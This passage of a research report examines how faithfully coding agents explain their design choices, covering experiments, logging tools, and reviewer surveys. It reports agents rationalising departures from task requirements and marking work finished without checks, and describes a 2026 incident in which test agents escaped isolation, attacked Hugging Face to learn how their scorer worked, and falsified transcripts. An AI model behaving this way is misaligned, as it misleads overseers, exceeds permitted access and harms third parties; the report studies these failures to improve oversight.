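Agents followed the pattern in the task files far more often than the one in the project files. When all three task files used the less usual option and the project files did not, agents adopted it in 347 of 360 trials. When the project files used it and the task files did not, they adopted it in 13 of 360. The task files also differed in influence. One of the GPT agents sent the number as text in none of 15 trials when two particular task files did so, but in all 15 when the researchers moved the pattern to a different two. The file that lists tasks made the difference, and the researchers don't know why.

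"I send the number as text because the file that lists tasks does" would be a faithful explanation, but it is hard to imagine an agent giving that reason in a pull request. It might more naturally write that text avoids problems with very large numbers. That is true, but it would have been just as true in the trials where the agent sent a number instead.

Zhu and colleagues did not systematically examine the agents' stated reasons, so it is unknown whether the agents wrote such things. Their program checked only the finished code. In 45 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see project files that used a different format for the number. It explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of those trials, but followed the task files anyway. Nobody counted how often it named the nearby code as its reason or gave a different one. That count would make the study a direct test of design rationale, because the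 experiment has already established what drove the choice.

Explicit instructions had a much clearer effect. When every existing file used the old format, agents given a written rule that the new format took priority used the new one in 59 of 60 trials. Agents given a code example but no rule did so in 38 of 60, and agents given neither never did. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's standing instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120 trials. If an agent in this situation writes that it used the new format because the rule required it, a reviewer has good reason to believe it, since the agents never used the format without guidance.

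*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), published before the results, describes the plan for a study of larger choices that is now under way. The study will test when Claude Code and Codex write a function themselves and when they add an outside library, and will measure how accurately they disclose the libraries they add.

### What agents report on longer tasks

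Unlike copying a format, building a realistic feature takes many decisions. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They noticed that an agent sometimes considers a design that meets a requirement, then settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

In one task, an agent had to write a function that repairs the failed parts of a data record while "preserving" the parts that had worked. It first considered applying new data only to the failed parts, but that would have lost an old error message. Although the task didn't require keeping that message, the agent switched to a design that would keep it but could overwrite the parts that had worked. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program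 failed two of its 69 tests.

In a modified version of the process, the agent was asked where it had departed from the task before it wrote any code. The message cast the agent as an adviser helping the project's maintainers revise their description. It now reported that its design violated a strict reading of the requirement. In the passages that Wang and Zhang quote, it blamed an ambiguity in the task and called its design the "simplest implementation", but didn't mention the old error message that had prompted the switch.

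How the researchers asked seems to have mattered. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 49.6% of the tasks when they used the adviser's role and a follow-up that made the agent check each reported choice. It solved 43.4% when they asked it directly whether it had departed from the task, no more than it solved without being asked anything. They argue that an agent asked as a developer has nothing to report, because it has already accepted its choice. The evidence for this is modest, since the difference is seven tasks out of 113 in single runs and measures whether the code improved, not whether the reports were accurate.

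Wang and Zhang did not test the reported reasons by changing the situation. They could have added a sentence to the task saying that old error messages don't matter, then checked whether the agent kept its first design. Without such a test, the reasoning text is good evidence of what the agent considered but weaker evidence of what determined its choice.

### People explain choices they did not make

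Engineers' explanations would not pass all of these tests either. In a well-known experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet they explained their choices by differences in quality and nobody mentioned position. The agents that copied one file and ignored the one next to it were also responding to position.

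Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed the swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

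Wu repeated the trick with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and on some questions Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to justify picking it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

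Wu also tested 15 language models by thanking each one for a choice it hadn't made. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models had access to their earlier answers, which the people did not. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always objected.

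Models had a different weakness, which was giving in to pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model did so more than 90% of the time. A reviewer who tells an agent that its reason is wrong may therefore get a new one just because she objected, even if the first was right.

None of this shows that engineers are as unreliable in explaining their designs as shoppers are in explaining their choice of stockings. People notice more swaps when they have views on the subject, and in experiments on moral and political attitudes they caught between a third and a half of the swaps. Ben argued against signed cookies in a meeting and would surely notice if someone thanked him for recommending them, but he might be less reliable about why he first disliked them.

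The fair comparison is between an agent's explanation and what an engineer would have written in the same position, and neither the agent nor the engineer has perfect access to the causes of a decision. An experimenter can return an agent to the same starting point and run it again with one thing changed, but can't make an engineer forget a meeting that may have influenced the decision.

### From short questions to engineering work

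The best measurements of faithfulness come from tasks that have little in common with building software. Mayne and colleagues used questions with two possible answers and a short list of features. They describe extending their measure from classification to free text as an open problem. In the login example, the agent had to think of the options itself, and the relevant features were spread across a repository, the instructions and its own test results.

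Long tasks also contain many decisions that depend on one another. If an experimenter deletes the cache client at the start, the agent reads different files, forms a different plan and may meet a different error an hour later. By the time it chooses where to keep the sessions, the two runs differ in many ways besides the client. She could reduce this by saving the run just before the choice and deleting the client then, but she would miss any influence the client had already had on the agent's plan.

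The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to pull requests. Mayne's figure of 7% for highly misleading explanations, for example, could be well above or below the true figure for pull request descriptions. The general pattern is more likely to hold, because it appears in such different settings. Explanations contain real information on average, but an individual explanation can sound confident and be wrong. The risk is probably greatest where the cause doesn't sound like a reason, such as a parameter's name or a file's location, and repositories contain many such details.

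Better evidence would require counterfactual tests on long tasks, and those tests are expensive. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a whole investigation with CHIVE, on mostly short prompts, costs one or two dollars. One run of GPT-5.6-Luna on a DeepSWE task cost Wang and Zhang about 64 cents. At that price, testing one possible reason for one decision would cost about $39, with 30 runs of the original task and 30 with a single change, the same numbers CHIVE uses.

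## Records of reasons kept while an agent works

When Ana, Ben and Chloe met for half an hour about the login sessions, Chloe's notes were the only record. Nobody wrote down where Ben looked up the traffic figures, or what Ana considered but didn't mention. If they had given the task to a coding agent, its trajectory would list every file it opened, every command it ran, the result of each, and any code it wrote and later deleted. It would often include the agent's chain of thought as well.

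Logging an agent's requests and results resembles the historian method, in which an observer records what designers do, more than the other capture methods that Lee and later writers listed. The logging takes almost no extra work, because the software around the model has to pass along every request and result anyway, but somebody still has to infer the reasons.

### What a log can prove

Suppose the agent chose the in-memory cache, and its trajectory contains these invented entries.

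| Time | Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent opens the file that contains the cache client | The agent had the client's code before it chose | Whether the client influenced the choice |
| 10:09 | It times both options, and the cache is faster | It had evidence about speed before it chose | Whether the difference in speed mattered |
| 10:15 | It writes a version with the database table, then deletes it | It tried the table | Why it dropped the table |
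| 10:40 | It writes "The cache is faster" in the pull request | It gave this reason afterwards | Whether this was the reason |

The log is most useful for disproving an explanation. If the agent writes in the pull request that it timed both options and the log contains no such test, the claim is false. If it writes that the clinics' contract ruled out signed cookies, but it never opened the contract and nobody mentioned it in the session, the contract can't have been the reason for the choice. A maintainer can check both claims without running the agent again.

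Confirming an explanation is harder, because the agent had access to everything it read before 10:15, and most of that probably made no difference. To separate the effect of the cache's speed from that of the existing client, someone would still need to run a counterfactual test like those experimenters use. The log may also omit options that the agent passed over without writing about them.

Even the factual entries in a log can mislead. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 45 working sessions with a coding agent and found that 40 of the agent's 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded. Software that logged only the requests would show all 40 edits as made.

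### Linking code to the test that changed it

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores a reason for each repair as it makes it. One language model writes a short program, and the same model or another writes tests for it. When a test fails, the model that wrote the program receives the error and returns a corrected version with an explanation of the cause. TraceCoder then compares the two versions and, for every snippet that changed, stores the failed test, the repair round, the error message and the model's explanation. The error message comes straight from the software that ran the test, so the model can't misreport it.

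One of the paper's examples is a program that converts numbers to Roman numerals. The first version turned 4 into IIII because its table had no entry for IV. After the repair, a maintainer who points at the table sees the test that failed and its expected output.

This is stronger evidence than a description written at the end of a session, because the failed test prompted the repair. It shows why something had to change, but not why the model chose this correction over another. TraceCoder also links the failure to everything that changed in that round. If the model tidies an unrelated line while fixing the table, TraceCoder links that line to the failure too.

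In several runs, the model that wrote the tests got the expected output wrong. If a line was changed to pass a faulty test, the record of why it changed is accurate, but the reason doesn't justify the change.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small Python tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, which completed 20 of them, an average of 20.7% of the snippets had a stored failure. With Grok-3-beta writing the code and DeepSeek-V3 the tests, the average was 30.0%. The remaining snippets had no recorded reason. The 30.0% is doubtful because it includes seven tasks that reportedly needed no repair but still have a failure stored for a quarter of their snippets. A higher percentage isn't necessarily better, since it can mean that the first version had more faults. The researchers did not test whether the stored history helped anyone understand the code.

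### Separating claims from proof

Agents also report tasks as finished without checking their work, and Soei addresses this weakness in their accounts. Khan and Kumar, who work at Intel, designed it to read the logs that existing agents already produce. Soei treats an agent's statement that a task is done as a claim, which counts as verified only if the agent's last edit was followed by a check, such as running the tests, compiling the program or opening the changed page in a browser.

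Each entry in Soei's log carries a *hash*, a short code that the software computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Khan and Kumar built a prototype of the log and the checks on claims, but other parts of Soei exist only as a specification.

They ran the prototype on every session one of them had with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into *episodes*, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes, and the prototype classified 224 of these (25.1%) as ending without a check after the last edit.

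To estimate how often the prototype was wrong, one of the researchers read 30 episodes it had classed as unverified and 30 it had classed as verified. It was right about 25 of the first group and 29 of the second. The corrected share of unverified episodes is therefore

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

The first term covers the unverified episodes that the prototype identified, and the second covers those it missed. The result is 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

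The agent's own to-do lists looked worse. Of the 322 items it marked as completed after editing files for them, it marked 186 (57.8%) without running any check after the edit.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a check. The prototype's first version classed 42.1% of episodes as unverified, partly because it didn't recognise some of the informal scripts the agent used for testing. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks, and more often the agent just ran the program it had changed. The prototype recorded only that a check had run, so a failed check still counted as proof. But the developer may have tested some changes by hand, which the log wouldn't show. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rates could be very different elsewhere.

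A stated reason is also a claim, but Soei's method can verify only part of it. The speed test at 10:09 would support the claim that the cache is faster, but no check that runs after the edit can show that the agent chose the cache for its speed.

### Reasons left in earlier sessions

The decision behind a commit may come from a different session than the one that produced it. Khan and Kumar linked two sessions when one read a file that the other had last changed, and found 24 such pairs. They then tried a simpler rule, which links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the end of the first. This rule found seven pairs, including six of the 24, so it missed three quarters of them.

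It missed so many because the agent usually returned to a file much later, with a median gap of 8.8 days between writing a file in one session and reading it in another. Some of the 24 pairs may be false links, since the prototype identified files by location and couldn't tell whether someone had replaced one in the meantime. Still, a maintainer who opens only the session behind a commit could easily miss the reasons for it.

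She might not find them in Soei's log either. It leaves out the developer's messages, the agent's messages and reasoning, the text of commands and their output. Khan and Kumar had good reason to leave these out, since 1,326 records in 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. The log can show that a check followed an edit, but not what the agent was thinking during the edit. A team that keeps this log and deletes the original transcripts for security would lose the stated reasons.

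### Reasons in the commit message

*Lore* proposes that the agent write its reasons into the commit message when it saves a change. They go in labelled lines at the end, which Git, a widely used version control program, can already search. For the database table, an agent working for Ana's team might write:

> Constraint: The contract requires us to end a stolen session within a minute
>
> Rejected: Signed cookie | stays valid until it expires
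>
> Confidence: high
>
> Directive: Do not keep copies of sessions on the web servers without checking the one-minute limit
>
> Not-tested: More than 200 requests a second

The proposal also has lines for how much of the system a change might affect, how hard it would be to undo, what the author tested and which other commits are related. All are optional. Before the next agent edits a file, it can look up the constraints and rejected options from earlier commits, and so avoid proposing the signed cookie again.

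Because the message is part of the commit, it stays attached to the change it describes. It can still go out of date, as ADR 7 could, so the proposal includes a command for finding constraints that may no longer apply.

*Lore* argues that an agent already has the context of its decision when it commits, so people would only need to review what it writes. Experiments on faithfulness make this hard to take for granted. The agent writes its reasons at the end of its work, so it may first think of a rejected option while filling in the "Rejected" line. If that line lists signed cookies, for example, a reviewer who has the trajectory can check whether they came up before the agent's first edit. If they did, the agent considered the option in time, though the reviewer may still not know why the agent dropped it.

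The paper concedes that labelled lines make a record easier to audit but don't make it trustworthy, and that people may approve poor records without reading them. Nobody has tested the proposal. The paper suggests having two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one without, and comparing measures such as how often agents propose approaches already rejected. With only one team on each side, Lore's effect would be hard to separate from differences between the teams.

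### Intent extracted after the session

AfterVibe uses a model to write the record of reasons after the session ends. The model receives the code change and the conversation that led to it, including the developer's messages. Those messages are good evidence of what she asked for, because she wrote them before the agent wrote the code.

In *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), the model writes a specification that covers the intent and rationale, the essential design decisions, facts that nobody could learn from the existing code, and a list of required behaviours. In one specification, for a program that deletes leftover records when a customer's account is removed, the model wrote that the program must look for records before deleting them, so that only records that exist use up a limited allowance of writes. The specification also included a warning that a certain service had no such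 limit, so the program had to restrict how many requests it sent there at once.

Paltenghi and Chandra, who work at Meta, tested specifications from 72 of the company's internal coding sessions. For each one, they gave a new agent the specification and the code as it stood before the change, and asked it to make the change again. They scored the result out of 6:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of required behaviours present + 1 if a model judges that the whole change fits the original intent

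The list of behaviours used for scoring came from the session, not from the specification. The new agent scored an average of 5.06 when it worked from the specification and 4.23 when it worked from the description that the developer had submitted for code review. The specifications were about three times as long as the descriptions, but a shorter version, about as long as the descriptions, still scored 4.81, so length explains only part of the difference. The comparison also puts the developers at a disadvantage, because they were writing for reviewers who had the code in front of them.

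A model then revised the specifications that had scored below 6, up to three times each, and the average score rose to 5.74. The researchers kept the best attempt for each session, so the average could not have fallen, and some of the increase may be due to chance.

A specification can score well on this test if it contains enough detail to rebuild the code, whether or not its reasons are true. If the specification had given tidiness as the reason the program looks for records first, an agent could have followed the same instruction and earned the same score. The template also has no section for rejected options, so the specification may omit them even when they came up in the conversation.

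### Rebuilding the argument for a patch

A reconstructed argument can also help an agent find its own mistakes. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RETRACE, a system that does this after an agent has written a patch (a proposed fix for a reported problem).

RETRACE first has a model read the problem report and the trajectory, with the patch hidden. The model collects the repository evidence that the agent relied on, arranges the reasoning into steps, and states what repair follows from them. Each step must be supported by the report, the evidence or an earlier step. Hiding the patch keeps the model from using the finished code to fill gaps in the argument.

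The model then works backward from the patch and the trajectory, with the report removed, to describe the problem that the patch appears to solve. Suppose a clinic reports that logging out doesn't end a session, and the agent responds by shortening the time before every session expires. The model would infer from that patch that sessions were lasting too long, which is not what the clinic reported.

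RETRACE compares the inferred problem with the reported one and rates them as the same, partly the same or different. It also checks whether the patch carries out the repair proposed in the argument. If something doesn't match, it sends the agent a plan for revising the code, the reasoning or both.

Li and colleagues tested this method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with tests for each. They compared the method with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch directly against the report.

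| Model | Solved without review | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 281 (56.2%) | 274 (54.8%) | 316 (63.2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 379 (75.8%) | 370 (74.0%) | 397 (79.4%) |

On 120 of the problems, GPT-5 mini solved 60 without RETRACE, 68 with either half of the method alone and 73 with both halves.

RETRACE's advantage over ordinary review was less clear with OpenHands, a different set of tools for the agent. GPT-5 mini solved 45 of the 120 problems without review, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE, so most of the improvement came from ordinary review. Each figure is from a single run, and a difference of four or five problems could be chance.

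RETRACE therefore seems to help agents solve more problems, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether the reconstructed arguments describe how the agent reached its patch. They state that they do not claim to recover the true cause of a failure. The same model writes the patch and both reconstructions, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding. The method also tends to produce a tidy account, because it asks for connected steps and leaves out abandoned ideas. A model has compared the resulting justification with the code, but a maintainer would still have to search the trajectory for the options the agent tried and dropped.

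### Inferring motive from transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents did and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with their chains of thought.

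The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The order of events supports this conclusion over the more obvious guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, and many were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal more about the scorer.

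As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were worried about, so the agents' main reason rested on a false belief. Someone who reconstructed the motive from the facts about the scorer would probably have missed that reason, because there was no check to get around. The transcripts and messages recorded the belief while the agents were acting on it.

The evidence for this motive is stronger than a pull request description could provide, because the agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and their actions all fit it. The investigators still hedged with phrases such as "seemed" and "seems to have been", and called their answers to the investigation's questions preliminary. Individual agents also joined for other reasons. They recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, but believed it would be useful to the group and were inclined to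 help their peers.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Many agents looked for ways to alter them because they expected the scorer to read them, and some made a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. The investigators found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale. A log proves the order of events only if the agent can't falsify it. Soei's hashes would expose a later change to an entry, but not an entry that was false when the software stored it.

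Other gaps came from the investigation itself. The data did not include all the agents' activity. The investigators had so much text that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited how many passages of reasoning the investigators could quote, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for some of the evidence.

Transcripts also can't show why the models were disposed to act this way. The Decoder reported that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to cover how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would need the training records as well as the transcripts to answer the second question.

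### Finding the reason in the log

These records take up little storage. Khan and Kumar's log of more than five months of one developer's sessions takes up 15 megabytes, and their program can check the whole chain of hashes in about a third of a second. TraceCoder's databases for small programs were typically about 50 kilobytes.

These records take a long time to read. The 45 sessions contained 102,233 records, or about 2,300 per session, and the longest session spanned 43 days. A maintainer who wants to know why the agent dropped the database table might need only two or three of them. The problem was much larger in the METR investigation, where three people spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and still could not read everything themselves.

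Searching for a word such as "cookie" helps only if the agent used that word. A model can search by meaning, but Argus was wrong about most of the sentences it labelled as alternatives, and a full log gives a model far more text to mislabel. People can also miss a reason simply because there is too much to read, as the Ariane 5 reviewers did.

Lore and AfterVibe reduce the reading by keeping a short account instead of the full log. But whoever writes the account has to decide what matters before anyone has asked a question, and a model may get the reasons wrong. Linking the account to the log entries behind it would help. Soei's design includes such links for the connections it infers, so that a reader can see the evidence for each one. The maintainer could then go from "Rejected: database table" to the point in the log where the agent deleted its first version, and read what came just before.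 An investigator who asks about something the account left out would still have to search the full log, if the team has kept it.

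## How readers and reviewers use recorded reasons

Recording reasons is worth the effort only if people who read them make better decisions than people who don't, and researchers have seldom tested whether they do. *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* (2008) reviewed more than 30 years of work and concluded that many rationale projects, if not most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

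### Experiments with human-written rationale

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who were reusing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem and had documents describing the solution and the reasons for it. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that these documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including some about the reasons for decisions and the possible choices. The unanswered questions included some about the properties of the interfaces and how the product carried out its functions.

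Horner and Atwood describe the same 41% as a share of the questions about rationale alone. That would be a worse result, because it would mean the documents left most of those questions unanswered. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the designers often wanted to know how the thing worked, which a list of reasons would not have told them. Either way, the figure measures how much the documents covered, not whether the answers led to better designs.

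In *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?*, Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000) asked people from industry and universities to predict what a change would affect in two complex embedded systems, with or without a document explaining the reasons for the architecture. Those who had the document were faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The document had been written after the fact, so the positive result is some evidence that maintainers can benefit from a reconstructed rationale.

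In *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, Falessi, Becker and Cantone (2006) ran a laboratory test of a documentation technique they had invented. Postgraduate students made design decisions, alone and in teams, after the requirements had changed. When the students could use the recorded rationale, they made better decisions but were no more efficient.

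In all three studies, readers were given a record prepared for the purpose. Ordinary designers may produce much poorer records. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC to about twelve software designers in 20 minutes, then gave them 15 minutes to lay out the choices for a device that stops a gas jet from causing explosions. Nearly a third of what the designers said was about the notation, such as whether an item was an option or a criterion. The designers ran out of time before linking "reliable" to any of the options.

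Six of the designers later gave the diagram an average rating of 2.2, on a scale from 1 to 7, for including the relevant options and criteria. Eight months later, none of those who replied had used QOC again or expected to. They would probably have done better with more practice, but anyone who inherited the diagram would have relied on a record that its own makers thought was poor.

### What reviewers say about agents' pull requests

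Reviewers of a coding agent's changes usually get the agent's reasons from the pull request description. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they judge such changes. Each answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

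Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-authored changes, 24.3% the same trust and 10.9% higher trust. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving such a change. The table shows how some other answers differed.

| Answer | For human-authored changes | For AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
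| *What most often settles approval* | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| The explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| *What the reviewer does about a doubt she can't resolve in time* | | |
| Approves and documents the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Asks for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Blocks the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

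Few respondents approve a change mainly because of its explanation, whether a person wrote the code (15.9%) or an agent did (8.8%). The difference could be chance, but other answers also suggest that explanations count for less when an agent wrote the code. When respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent, understanding the intent from the description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for human-written code to 4.01 for agent-written code, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. The share who ask for clarification when they check difficult logic fell from 70.9% to 50.0%.

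One respondent said, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to." About 30% of those who found AI-authored changes harder to approve mentioned unclear intent or doubted that any human understood the change. About 40% of the same group mentioned missing project context, which the models in Zhou's experiments also tended to leave out.

Respondents seemed to want somebody they could question. For human-authored changes, 16.3% wanted a statement along the lines of "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 33.9% for AI-authored ones. The share who wanted the name of a maintenance owner was similar for both, at 13.8% and 12.6%. With a name, the reviewer knows whom to contact when something breaks, but that person may not know why the agent wrote the change as it did.

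These figures are all self-reported, and the survey's design may have enlarged the differences. Each pair of questions appeared on one page with the human version first, so respondents could tell they were being asked to compare. They may also have pictured different kinds of change, such as a small fix from a colleague and a large, scattered one from an agent. Even so, about half the respondents kept the same approval criterion for human and agent changes, and they used about as many ways of checking difficult logic in each.

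Practice in repositories looks less strict, since most agents' pull requests have no record of human review. The people who merge these changes may not be the ones who answer surveys about reviewing them. When reviewers do engage, they seem to spend somewhat more effort on AI-generated code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect distrust, or code that needed more correction.

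### Labels and complexity

An experimenter can separate distrust of AI from the quality of its code by showing people the same code under different labels. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 developers in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. Each developer reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, the code was simple or complex, and the researchers controlled for whether the revision was correct.

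The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but code complexity did. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the label changed this effect.

Rahman's respondents may still have reported their attitudes accurately. They were thinking about whole pull requests, with unknown authors, generated tests and uncertain ownership, whereas the developers in the experiment could accept or reject a single revision. A reviewer could distrust agents' pull requests because they are often large and badly explained, yet treat a small revision the same whoever wrote it. There may also be an effect too small for the experiment to detect. But the survey isn't evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they know an AI wrote the code.

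Two smaller laboratory studies did find that authorship information affected how people checked code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used eye tracking and brain imaging with 37 students, who accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as written by a machine, in this case an automatic repair tool from before language models. Ningzhi Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 28 students checking and repairing code from a language model. Those told where the code came from searched and verified more, and reported a higher mental workload.

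*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats Tang's experiment as strong evidence for telling reviewers where a change came from, but notes that the students worked on short fragments of code. The label only prompted people to look for evidence themselves, and that evidence helped them with the repairs.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found policies on AI in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. About half of those policies require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require human involvement. Disclosure lets maintainers decide where to spend their time, but on this evidence it is unlikely to make reviewers more accurate.

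It is also unclear whether reviewers want the full record of how a change came about. Developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed on whether seeing the history of someone's exchanges with an AI would affect their review. They agreed more about their own work, where they wanted to tell the AI's edits from code they had written by hand. One wanted to see which prompts had produced which sections, to help revisit the reasons for a change.

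### When an explanation helps a reader catch an error

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a model's output without making them better at judging it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), 173 programmers attempted a small JavaScript problem and then received an AI-generated solution to help them improve their answers. Regardless of expertise, they adopted more of the solution when it came with AI-written comments. The experiment measured how much code they adopted, so it doesn't show whether the comments helped them tell good code from bad.

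In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people answered questions with help from a language model whose responses were sometimes wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. They could look up the sources, and they could see a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

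Written guidance can also direct a reviewer's attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found a greater number of minor problems than the other developers, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. An agent's pull request description might similarly draw the reviewer to the part of the change it discusses, though the experiment didn't test this.

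Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations reduced mistaken acceptance of an AI's answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people who received an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. If the explanation marks a path, the reader can check whether it runs into a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. There was less to gain in easy mazes, because people could find the exit themselves. The difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a right answer also affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

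Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) draws on experiments of this kind to argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. For a code reviewer, this means an explanation is useful when checking it takes less effort than redoing the work.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a change is wrong, and a wrong change would cost the team 20 hours later. The reviewer can do one of three things:

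- If she accepts the change unchecked, the expected cost is 0.05 × 1,200 minutes = 60 minutes.
- If she works out the solution again herself, she spends 90 minutes and, let us assume, catches any error.
- If she checks the explanation, she spends 10 minutes and misses one error in ten. The expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes.

Checking is clearly the best choice here. But if the explanation is so vague that checking it takes 70 minutes, the total rises to 76, and she does better to merge the change without checking. An explanation that is quick to check can also be useless, if the check passes whether or not the change is wrong. She then spends ten minutes and still faces the full 60. This might happen if she reads a clear paragraph that agrees with the code but repeats the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

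Persuasive writing can also lead a reviewer to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose the fluent description convinces her that the chance of an error is only 0.5%. She now expects to lose an average of 6 minutes by accepting the change unchecked, so she skips the ten-minute check, even though the real expected loss is still 60 minutes.

The same reasoning may help explain why the developers in Singh's experiment accepted more incorrect revisions to complex code. Working out the right answer takes more effort when the code is harder, so it is more tempting to accept the answer on offer. An explanation could be most valuable here, provided that it makes the complex part easier to check.

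Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish validation that a contributor supplies from validation that a reviewer has to reconstruct. Even with a test result, the reviewer may still have to work out whether the test covered the risky case and ran in a realistic environment. In their survey, 11.1% of respondents rewrite at least part of the difficult logic to check human-authored changes, and 20.5% do so for AI-authored ones, so some reviewers already choose this laborious method. The researchers propose measuring review time and accuracy with and without evidence that reviewers can check independently. Their survey can't show how much time such evidence would save.

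### Four kinds of claim a reviewer can check

A single description usually mixes claims that take a minute to check with claims that nobody on the team could check in a week. Suppose Ana's team still keeps its login sessions in the database, and an agent changes the nightly job that deletes the expired ones. It writes in the pull request:

> The job now deletes expired sessions in groups of 1,000. I ran the full test suite after the change and it passed. I decided against a single delete command because it would lock the sessions table for several minutes. I wanted to keep the site responsive for clinics that open early.

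Ana can check a claim about the code by reading the change, which shows whether the job deletes sessions in groups of 1,000. She should also look for changes the description leaves out, since agents sometimes omit significant ones. This takes a few minutes, and she doesn't need to know how the agent reached its design. The description helps her know what to look for, and if it is wrong, she can see that in the code.

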